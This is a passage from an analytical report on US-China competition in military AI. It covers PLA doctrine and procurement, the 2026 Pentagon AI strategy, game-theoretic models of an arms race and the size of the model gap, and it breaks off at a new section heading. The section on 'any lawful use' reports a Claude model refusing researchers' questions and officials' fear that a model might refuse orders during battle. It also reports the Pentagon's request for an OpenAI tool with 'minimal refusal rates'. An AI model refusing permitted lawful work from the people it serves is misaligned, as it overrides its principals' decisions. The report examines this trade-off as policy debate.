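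Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, reported that some PLA thinkers carried this reasoning further and expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. Chen Hanghui, of an army command college in Nanjing, concluded that people would then have to hand most decisions to machines. Similar reasoning applies to the 15-minute review. Once machines do everything else in seconds, the side that drops the review acts first, and the other side feels pressure to drop it too.

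Decision overmatch leaves one commander unable to keep up with an enemy commander who still understands the battle, whereas after a singularity neither commander would understand it.

Chen and those who agree with him were forecasting, and their forecast does not show what the PLA has decided. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and thinks it keeps the definitions vague on purpose. Kania later found that Chinese military writers use "intelligentized" in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways. The Department of Defense's annual report on the PLA, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), still described the theory and doctrine in December 2025 as work in progress.

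### War as a contest between systems

Chinese officers have written much more definitely about how to win. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND study of Chinese military texts, explains that the PLA now sees war as a clash between "operational systems", and no longer mainly as armies destroying each other. An operational system is everything a side has connected to fight a campaign. It has five parts: command, firepower, reconnaissance, information warfare and support. The command part turns what reconnaissance finds into orders for the rest, so an attack on it affects all the others.

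System destruction warfare is the PLA's name for winning by paralysing the other side's operational system. Engstrom found four kinds of target in the Chinese texts:

- the flow of information, such as the data links between a radar and a missile battery;
- the essential functions, including command posts and reconnaissance;
- the structure that holds the system together, such as the hubs through which many units connect;
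- the opponent's timing, meaning its cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and assessment.

The last of these closely resembles Boyd's loop, although the PLA mostly wants to break the enemy's loop rather than get inside it, as Boyd proposed. Red Diamond's *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025) sets out the order of attack that American soldiers should expect. The PLA would first hit command posts and headquarters with missiles, jamming or cyber attacks. It would then attack advanced weapons and supporting units, and finally morale.

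Suppose an American headquarters needs 15 minutes from sighting to strike, while a Chinese one needs 60. The Chinese staff could spend years getting down to 15, or it could jam the link that carries the American sightings. If the Americans take two hours to restore the link, a target sighted just as the jamming starts waits two and a quarter hours for a strike. Any target sighted in the first 75 minutes of the outage waits more than 60 minutes, so for that time the Chinese headquarters is faster without having changed how it works. Wuthnow, a specialist on the PLA at the US National Defense University, says in a briefing on the theory that the enemy loses the will and ability to resist once its system stops working, but only if China's own system keeps working.

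Since 2021, PLA writers have discussed a newer core concept called multi-domain precision warfare. According to the Department of Defense, the PLA would link its sensors and forces under a centralised command, use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American system, and attack them with forces from every domain. Deciding quickly matters chiefly because it would let the PLA strike a weak point before the Americans can protect it.

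### How strong is the evidence?

Outsiders studying the PLA have a great deal of writing by Chinese officers, a useful record of what the PLA tries to buy, some accounts of its exercises, and almost no evidence of how it performs in war.

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published between 2020 and 2022, of which 59 discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, and defence industry researchers wrote 16. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. Others wrote that the services struggle to share data, that data from exercises differs from data from a real war, and that the PLA lacks standards for testing intelligent weapons. American officers would recognise many of these problems, since their own squadrons keep pilots' qualifications in local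 files.

The same writers worried about losing control. Most expected new military technology to encourage pre-emptive strikes and make escalation harder to manage. Some feared that officers would trust AI too much, or that enemies would corrupt its training data. They still favoured building military AI because they saw it as China's best chance of overtaking a stronger military.

These articles are good evidence of what Chinese experts debate among themselves, but weaker evidence of what the PLA has. Many authors would not know about secret programmes, and those who do can't publish what they know. Censorship may also have removed the sharpest criticism. Some complaints are out of date, such as the claim that AI could not reason or handle abstract ideas. But a better model doesn't digitise paper logbooks or supply records of a war that China has not fought.

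Purchases are stronger evidence, because an office has to commit money. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in the 2020 records of PLA units and state-owned defence firms, and sorted them into seven uses. Autonomous vehicles made up the largest share and command a small one. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

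In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests cover command in many forms. One office wanted software to forecast events from news and other open sources. Another wanted a system that would automatically match intelligence reports about the same location, which is also one of Maven's first steps. A third asked for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests covered finding, fixing and tracking, the first half of the kill chain. The requests contain much less information about who would approve a strike, or how.

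A request shows that some PLA office wants a tool. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute think tank, cites a separate count of 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years, so companies did take on many jobs. Neither figure shows that a tool worked or that soldiers use it, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. By now most of these projects must have succeeded or failed, but nobody outside the PLA has published the results.

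Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that the PLA was using language models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, in cyber training exercises. Procurement records in their report also show the PLA seeking servers able to run these models for a command system. These details come from ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an agency story that the site reworked with AI, so they need some caution. The committees also want Washington to restrict Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress the threat.

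DeepSeek and Alibaba models make sense for an army because the companies have published the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, for many of them. A PLA unit can copy such a model onto an isolated network and run it without asking the company. It would be very unlikely to face a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, which took most of a year to work through.

Computing power is a firmer limit. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in November 2026 that the PLA was trying to get round export controls to buy Nvidia chips because Chinese processors still lag. A chip shortage probably makes it harder to train large models than to run finished ones. An army that only wants to recognise ships in satellite pictures needs far less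 computing power.

According to a summary by SANA, Syria's state news agency, the commission reports that PLA training in 2026 included AI for recognising targets, dividing them among weapons and supporting command decisions. This is better evidence than a request, since troops have at least tried the tools. But organisers choose what an exercise contains, and no published account gives the error rates or the time saved. The PLA also trains against "blue forces", units that copy American equipment, rules and tactics. The quality of that training depends on how closely these units resemble American forces.

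War would settle many of these doubts, but China last fought a major one in 1979, against Vietnam. The nearest thing to a recent test came in May 2025, when Pakistani pilots in Chinese-built fighters shot down Indian aircraft. That clash offers some evidence about Chinese missiles and radars but little about Chinese command, because Pakistani officers made the decisions.

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) conclude in *Peace Disease* that the PLA could have serious difficulty with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, striking and assessing targets that planners had not listed beforehand. Decision overmatch requires this skill. Their conclusion draws on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who have dealt with the PLA directly. Such targets include a rocket launcher that stays in place for only ten minutes,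 but not American air bases, which the PLA has had years to plan attacks on.

### Where Chinese aims differ

The American and Chinese militaries both want machines to fuse reports and advise commanders, but they assume different kinds of commanders. Under the American strategy for a joint network, junior officers should know their superior's intent well enough to act alone when the links fail. PLA newspapers have complained for a decade about the "five incapables" of some officers, who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision support partly to make up for officers it doesn't trust.

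AI also reduces the staff needed for central control. Suppose 40 brigades each send a theatre headquarters three decisions an hour. If each of these 120 decisions takes an officer five minutes, the headquarters needs ten officers who do nothing else. If software prepares each case so well that one minute is enough, it needs two. Armies have traditionally delegated partly because the centre couldn't keep up, and that reason weakens as the software improves. But when a jammer cuts the links, all 40 brigades are left waiting for decisions.

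The PLA's command structure may also keep it from using the tools well. Military commanders share authority with political commissars, officers who represent the Communist Party. Jones and colleagues expect this arrangement to cause disagreement and limit initiative in combat. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suspects that centralised decision-making may make it harder for the PLA to benefit from decision support. A faster warning saves little time if the brigade that receives it must ask permission to react.

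Purges have probably tightened control further. Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that Xi has removed or suspended several of the most senior officers since 2023, and that the commission found authority to make war is now more concentrated than at any time since Mao Zedong. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong reason to follow the machine's recommendation, since they can blame it if things go wrong. No one has tested this, but it would add a political motive to ordinary automation bias.

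Chinese planners also expect more from prediction. According to the Department of Defense, the PLA believes it can work out the nature of future wars in advance, then use quantitative wargames and simulation to "design" operations that will win them. Boyd, by contrast, doubted that any plan would survive surprises, so he wanted officers who could cope with them. The PLA's approach suits the opening of a campaign against fixed bases in known positions. Like any automated planning, it would do badly if the enemy made a move that its designers had left out.

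The United States and China also spread new military technology differently. The Pentagon has named a few "pace-setting projects", such as Agent Network, and ordered every command to copy them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds no single Chinese equivalent. It describes a diffusion model in which a commercial technique enters the military through competitions and small contracts. If the technique works, larger orders and new doctrine follow. The policy behind this is military-civil fusion, a state effort to move technology and people between civilian firms and the armed forces.

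The institute thinks this gives China an advantage in scale. The purchasing records show many small trials and a growing range of suppliers, but no one has traced a tool from trial to general use across the PLA. Many requests also exclude firms less than three years old. The American approach has produced a more visible result so far in the spread of Maven, though Beijing doesn't publish user numbers as Washington does.

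### Russia's wartime record

Soviet officers described a version of the goal before the Americans did. Around 1980 they wrote of a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network of sensors, command posts and long-range missiles that could fire on a target soon after finding it. American analysts studied these writings, and the ideas influenced the Pentagon's plans for networked war in the 1990s. Soviet theorists also developed reflexive control, feeding an opponent information that leads it to make, apparently freely, the decision its enemy wants. In Boyd's terms this attacks the opponent's orientation, and it doesn't require deciding faster.

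Russia's recent AI programme is much weaker than China's. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but Russia has few advanced chips, and many of its software engineers emigrated after 2022. Its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed weaknesses in its command system. Many soldiers learned of the attack only as it began. Units talked on ordinary phones and unencrypted radios, which Ukrainians overheard, and a long column of vehicles stalled for days north of Kyiv.

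The lower levels improved quickly. The Royal United Services Institute found later in 2022 that Russian artillery could open fire within three to five minutes of a drone spotting a target, though it took far longer when the report came by other routes. Much of this speed came from putting drone crews in direct contact with batteries. Units also improvised their own networks, and many shared drone video on Discord, an American chat service. Russian military bloggers protested when their government blocked it in October 2024. The defence ministry has since been developing a shared battlefield map called Svod, but outsiders know little about how well it works.

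Evidence from the war in Ukraine is the strongest kind, because it comes from fighting an enemy who fights back. It shows that Russian drone crews and gun batteries are fast, but their command is often slow. Jamming was Russia's most effective way to disrupt Ukrainian decisions and strikes, including those with Excalibur shells. Chinese practice is similar in this respect, and the two may become more alike. The Department of Defense reports that the PLA is studying both armies in Ukraine, and the commission thinks Russian experience with drones could supply some of the realistic data that Chinese engineers lack.

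### Mirror-imaging and the missile gap

Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the mistake of assuming that a rival thinks and plans as you do. In May 1998, for example, India surprised American analysts by testing nuclear weapons. The new governing party had promised in its campaign to make India a nuclear power, but the analysts had discounted the promise, as they might have discounted one from an American candidate.

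China's aims are easy to mistake for America's because they partly overlap. Chinese officers studied American plans, and they want a shorter OODA loop. But an American planner who concludes that the PLA is building its own Maven may prepare for a contest of speed and spend money on faster software instead of spare radios and hidden command posts. Some Americans also make the opposite mistake and assume that Chinese officers have no scruples about untested AI. The Chinese writers Bresnick studied raised many of the same worries about trust and control as the Pentagon.

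The missile gap is the best-known case of overestimating a rival's weapons. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American analysts had few pictures of Soviet missile bases, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would want about that many. A 1958 estimate allowed for 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting, the US Air Force argued for even higher numbers, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

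Satellite photographs ended the argument in September 1961, when the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later evidence put the true number at about four, and the United States already had several times as many.

Like those Soviet factories, the PLA's 9,000 requests are evidence of capacity and interest. An analyst who counts each request as a working system will repeat the error of 1958. Armed services and companies with something to sell have the same reason to encourage that count as the Air Force had then.

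A few years later the Americans made the opposite mistake. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in 1965 that there was no sign that the Soviets were seeking a strategic nuclear force as large as America's. By about 1970 the Soviets had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed American forecasts of Soviet forces in 1974 and found that most of those from the 1960s had been too low. Mirror-imaging contributed to both mistakes. Analysts in 1958 assumed that Moscow would build as fast as a frightened America would, and McNamara assumed that it would stop at what he considered enough.

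American descriptions of China's military now conflict. Jones and colleagues complain that analyses of the PLA overwhelmingly stress its strengths. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, stresses that the PLA kept advancing towards its 2027 goals despite the purges. Spending figures vary even more, and none of them measures how well a headquarters makes decisions. A consultancy cited in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* estimates that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute puts total Chinese military spending in 2025 at $336 billion, roughly a third of the American figure. President Trump put China's spending at more than $4 trillion.

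On the evidence so far, Americans are more likely to overestimate China's ability to decide quickly than to underestimate it. Chinese experts think they are behind, the PLA has trouble with targets it has not planned for, and no one has shown its software working across the force. Americans may be more likely to underestimate China's ability to disrupt an opponent's decisions. System destruction is an established PLA doctrine backed by missiles, jammers and cyber units, and in the Center for a New American Security's wargames the Chinese team usually caused more disorder than it suffered. Either judgment could be wrong because the PLA is secretive. The distinction affects what to buy, since faster software addresses the risk of being outpaced, while backups address the risk of paralysis.

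### How Chinese writers read American intentions

Chinese analysts have to guess about Washington in the same way, and many assume the worst. The Department of Defense reports that Beijing sees both American parties as committed to containing China's rise. PLA researchers treat American strategy papers that call China a "pacing threat" as provocations that need an answer. Chinese officials also think the United States wants an external enemy to distract its public from problems at home. As a party to the quarrel, the Pentagon is not a neutral source on Chinese opinion, but Chinese officials have publicly denounced American export controls and arms sales to Taiwan in similar terms.

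Bresnick calls the result an "inverse anxiety". American experts fear that China has overtaken them in military AI, while Chinese experts believe that the United States is ahead. Both groups can be sincere, because each side knows its own delays firsthand but sees mostly the other's demonstrations. An officer in Beijing who reads about the DASH experiments will notice how far the best tool beat the human planners. He could more easily miss the colonel's remark that none of the tools was ready for use, or mistake it for modesty.

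Software may soon do some of this reading. Several PLA requests are for systems that collect foreign news, policy changes and think-tank reports and predict what will happen next. Probasco and colleagues warn that Washington may have to rethink how it signals to a government that relies on such tools.

Human readers already get mixed signals from the United States. The Pentagon says in its 2025 report on China that the United States does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" it. But the US Army promises overmatch in its main operations manual, and Admiral Paparo has told senators that his forces would act faster than any adversary in a crisis. Chinese planners have to prepare for the worse possibility, so they have good reason to give more weight to the manual and Paparo's statement.

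## Is this an arms race, and can a lead last?

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders a six-page memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), using the administration's new name for the Defense Department. Hegseth presents the adoption of AI as a race, and in one passage he calls it "the AI arms race". Political scientists use that term more narrowly. Whether their definition fits affects how much the United States or China can expect to gain by hurrying, and for how long.

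### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth expected the race in military AI to go on for years, and concluded that "speed wins." He told the department to treat slowness as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", but didn't define imperfect alignment or estimate either risk. The Navy repeated his judgment in its own strategy six months later. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

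Hegseth ordered seven lead projects, which he called "pace-setting".

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair elite units with technology firms to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Build AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up simulations, to stay ahead of enemies who use AI |
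| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading commercial AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and field AI agents for office work quickly and securely |

Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to demonstrate something to its future users. The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June, within that limit. Hegseth also gave every service, command and agency 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. The Pentagon's AI office ranks all of them by speed and impact.

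He wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. To speed up the approval of new software, he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute. His list of possible blockers includes data sharing, contracting and hiring, but also "test and evaluation and certification". An office that denies the AI office data has seven days to justify the refusal. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

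The Foreign Policy Research Institute makes a reasonable case for this impatience. It argues that the department's usual failure has been in adopting technology, not inventing it, and that only forced copying will spread good tools across so large an organisation. It also warns that sharing data more widely gives spies more to steal, and that the 30-day rule could make the military dependent on a few companies. It recommends pairing each waiver with continuous evaluation and tracking how long units take to undo a bad update. Hegseth's own measures for the projects cover speed, use and effect on missions, but not the rate of mistakes.

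### "Any lawful use"

The order that caused the most trouble was about contracts. Hegseth wanted AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the wording can't forbid a particular lawful use, which leaves the law and the Pentagon's own policies as limits. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policies.

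Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and on 3 March he made the decision formal under two laws.

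Anthropic challenged both designations in court and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found the measures "illegal and baseless" and concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

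The two laws set different tests. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case requires a bad motive, which she did not find. The majority in Washington read the other law, passed in 2018, as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

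The Pentagon holds that private companies should not constrain military action. Anthropic holds that AI models aren't yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons safely, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). In October, seventeen former national security officials supported the company in a court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that the ruling would discourage companies from building safeguards and cause the government to lose access to strong models while it competes with China.

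The other suppliers' decisions matter more to the race than either ruling. In May eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to supply AI to classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. Anthropic's refusal therefore changed who sold the software more than it changed what the military could do with it. The Pentagon had also wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A refusal by the tool can delay a lawful order when minutes count, but it can also be the only objection anyone raises to a bad order. An office that measures speed will record both as delay.

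### Does it meet the definition?

Five years before Hegseth's memo, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI was not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more countries increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other, not for domestic reasons. The countries must also have roughly comparable power and closely linked defence policies. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25 percent. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a standard example.

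Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race on power and policy, but not on spending. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have raised total spending by less than 1 percent. He added that AI is not a weapon but a technology with many uses, like electricity, so nobody can count it the way admirals once counted battleships.

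Senate appropriators have since proposed a total of $1.07 trillion for fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Picks Eight Finalists For Drone Dominance's Reusable Bomber Competition*. That is growth of about 6 percent a year before inflation from a little over $700 billion in 2020, well short of Wallace's threshold. Most of the increase would come in the final year, because Congress approved only about $840 billion for 2026. But one steep year on one side doesn't meet the definition, which requires abnormal growth on both, and China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year. Most of the American money also pays for people, ships, aircraft and missiles, so the total is a poor guide to AI spending.

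Adoption and official language have changed more. In 2021 Scharre could point to American ethical principles for military AI and a new "Responsible AI" memo. He advised governments to spend visibly on testing and to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because they might encourage rivals to take shortcuts. Hegseth has now used the phrase in an order and listed testing among the possible blockers. He also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command this autumn. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were already working to near-term deadlines for it.

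So nobody has yet shown that the competition fits the strict definition of an arms race. Scharre still considered it dangerous. He described it as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind. He also allowed a looser sense of "arms race" from biology, in which cheetahs and gazelles may both evolve to run faster over many generations without either gaining on the other. He feared a similar "arms race in speed" between armed forces.

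His other worry was that rivals would rush untested systems into service. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The case is good evidence that militaries skip tests when they are in a hurry, but weaker evidence that rivalry makes them do so, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline and not a foreign competitor.

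### Why speed is a relative good

Suppose two armies each need 60 minutes to get from a sighting to a strike. If one cuts its time to 20 minutes, it can act 40 minutes sooner than the other. Once its rival does the same, the lead is gone, and both armies have lost 40 minutes in which someone might have noticed a mistake. Much of that time was spent on copying and waiting rather than checking, but a late report could still arrive during the wait, or a superior could cancel the strike.

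The same thing can happen between an army and its targets. In the earlier model, where launchers stay in place for 30 minutes on average, 14 percent are still there at the end of a 60-minute cycle, and 51 percent at the end of a 20-minute cycle. If the launcher crews respond by leaving after 10 minutes on average, the figure for the 20-minute cycle falls back to 14 percent, because the cycle and the stay are both a third as long as before. The army now needs the faster cycle to do as well as it did at the start.

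Economists would call this kind of speed a relative good, meaning that its value depends on how much of it others have. Accuracy is different, because if both armies halve the number of buses they mistake for launchers, both benefit. Some speed is also worth having whatever the enemy does. A wounded soldier who reaches a surgeon 40 minutes sooner is better off even if the enemy's wounded do too.

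### Two games

Whether two rivals cut their checks depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Suppose each can stay slow by keeping full human checks or go fast by cutting them. In the tables, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The first number in each cell is for the United States and the second is for China.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China slow | China fast |
|---|---|---|
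| **US slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, each country would most like to be the only one that goes fast. If China stays slow, the United States gets 4 by going fast and 3 by staying slow. If China goes fast, the United States gets 2 by going fast and 1 by staying slow. Going fast is better either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed slow.

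**Stag hunt**

| | China slow | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US slow** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. In this game, each country prefers shared caution to a lead. The United States does best to match China, staying slow if China stays slow and going fast if China goes fast. Either pattern can last once both countries are in it.

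The games differ only in whether a lead is worth more than shared caution, which depends on what a government believes about its rival. A government that expects its rival to attack at the first opportunity will value a lead highly, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. One that thinks its rival is mainly afraid has less use for a lead and more reason to worry that its own hurried system, or its rival's, will make a mistake.

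Even in a stag hunt, fear can be enough to start the race. Let *p* be the probability, as the United States sees it, that China will stay slow. Staying slow is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to the United States on average, and going fast is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Staying slow is better only if *p* is more than one half. This calculation treats the payoffs as amounts and not just as a ranking, so the threshold depends on their size. If being slow alone means losing a war, it might be worth −5 instead of 1, and the United States would then need to be more than 87.5 percent sure that China would stay slow before doing the same.

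Two governments that both prefer shared caution can end up racing because each thinks the other wants a lead. Each will then treat the other's haste as proof of that. American and Chinese experts already tend to believe that the other country is ahead in military AI, which makes this mistake more likely.

Hegseth ranked the risk of slowness above the risk of bad alignment and did not make that ranking depend on what China does, like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. The ranking is doubtful when the speed comes from cutting human review. In the earlier example, a shorter review gained almost nothing against launchers that stay in place for half an hour, and it quadrupled the number of wrong objects approved. If a lead gained this way is worth so little, the payoffs are closer to a stag hunt. Neither game describes getting rid of copying and waiting, because an army that does so gives up little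 or no checking and benefits whatever its rival does.

Real governments have more options than the players in these games, because they choose again every year and can speed up some tasks and not others. They also can't easily see how long the other side's officers spend on each target.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

If a lead lasted for decades, a government might race for it even if that meant losing some accuracy. The gap between AI models is the easiest part of the lead to measure, and recent estimates mostly put it at six to nine months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GLM 5.3, a leading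 Chinese model, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. That figure comes from one test, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. On a different index that Tom's Hardware cites, the top Chinese model scored 47 and the top American one 65, a gap of 28 percent. The models and dates differ slightly, but most of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. When the best models already do well on a test, a clearly weaker model can score almost as high. An estimate in months is more useful here because it shows roughly how long an American advantage lasts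 before a Chinese model can do the same things.

The gap may be wider in some skills that armed forces want. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American AI testing institutes found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

### From a better model to a better army

Soldiers benefit from a model only once they have it. A military's lead in the field is roughly its country's lead in models, plus the time the rival takes to field a model, minus the time it takes to field its own. Suppose American models are eight months ahead, the Pentagon needs twelve months to field one, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) needs three. The American lead in the field is then 8 + 3 − 12 = −1 month, so Chinese units are a month ahead even though American laboratories are well ahead.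 If the Pentagon needs only one month, the lead is 8 + 3 − 1 = 10 months.

This calculation is a good argument for Hegseth's 30-day rule, provided that testers can do their work in that time. The record so far is not encouraging, since the Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified work off Anthropic's products. Switching to another company's model is harder than installing the same company's next version, but a military might have to do it during a war. Once the Pentagon has cut its delay to zero, any further lead has to come from better models or a slower rival.

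Several things shorten the lead. Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so the PLA can use them without building its own. For many military tasks, a model that is eight months old may be good enough. If both sides' software can already recognise a destroyer in a satellite image, a better model adds little. Engineers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Many observers credit it for part of China's progress, though several Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. Rivals can also learn from the many ideas the American military publishes about how to organise a headquarters.

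Espionage can shorten a lead that looks safe. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Central Intelligence Agency later estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have one in 1953. The Soviets tested theirs in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Stolen software is easier to use than stolen bomb designs because the thief doesn't need to build a plutonium industry first.

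Computing power is harder to steal. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that China's main constraint is advanced chips and memory, and that its abundant electricity, about twice what the United States generates, can't make up for the shortage. Washington has also tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese firms, and Tom's Hardware reports that the developer of GLM has allegedly delayed releases as a result. But an army short of chips can still run small models.

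Hegseth emphasized America's "combat-proven operational data from two decades," which he wrote that no other military can replicate. Much of it comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had no air force and little means of jamming American drones. That data would be a poor guide to finding Chinese ships in a war over Taiwan. The campaign against Iran has added more relevant records, but combat data also goes out of date. Russian jammers needed only six weeks to ruin the accuracy of the Excalibur shell in Ukraine.

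A lead in training and organisation probably lasts longest. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that new ways of fighting spread slowly when they cost a lot and force armed forces to reorganise. His best-known case is the aircraft carrier. The American and Japanese navies fought major battles with carriers in 1942, but China commissioned its first only in 2012, partly because it couldn't afford one for decades. Rivals can easily copy AI software, but they can't as easily copy a staff that has practised with it for years, knows when to distrust it, and shares its data across units. Unlike Chinese officers, American officers have also used these tools in a war. This kind of lead could last for years, but it depends on the training and testing that a hurried programme is most likely to cut.

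A longer lead might let the United States be more cautious, but only if its leaders knew how long a lead was enough. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow the development of AI only by as much as they are ahead of China. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". A government that never considers its lead large enough will not give up any of it to allow time for checking. If it also expects the lead to disappear within months, it has a reason to use that lead while it can, and its rival knows this.

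## How could faster decisions on both sides cause or widen a war?

A country may attack first if it expects a rival to use a short-lived lead. Faster decisions can strengthen that fear because they change how much an attacker gains by moving first and how long the other side has to find out whether an attack is really coming. They can also lead to fighting that neither government chose, when people or machines misread something and respond to it. The evidence is mostly reasoning, a few past accidents and a growing number of simulated crises, and some of it suggests that speed can also make war less likely.

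### The burglar and the first strike

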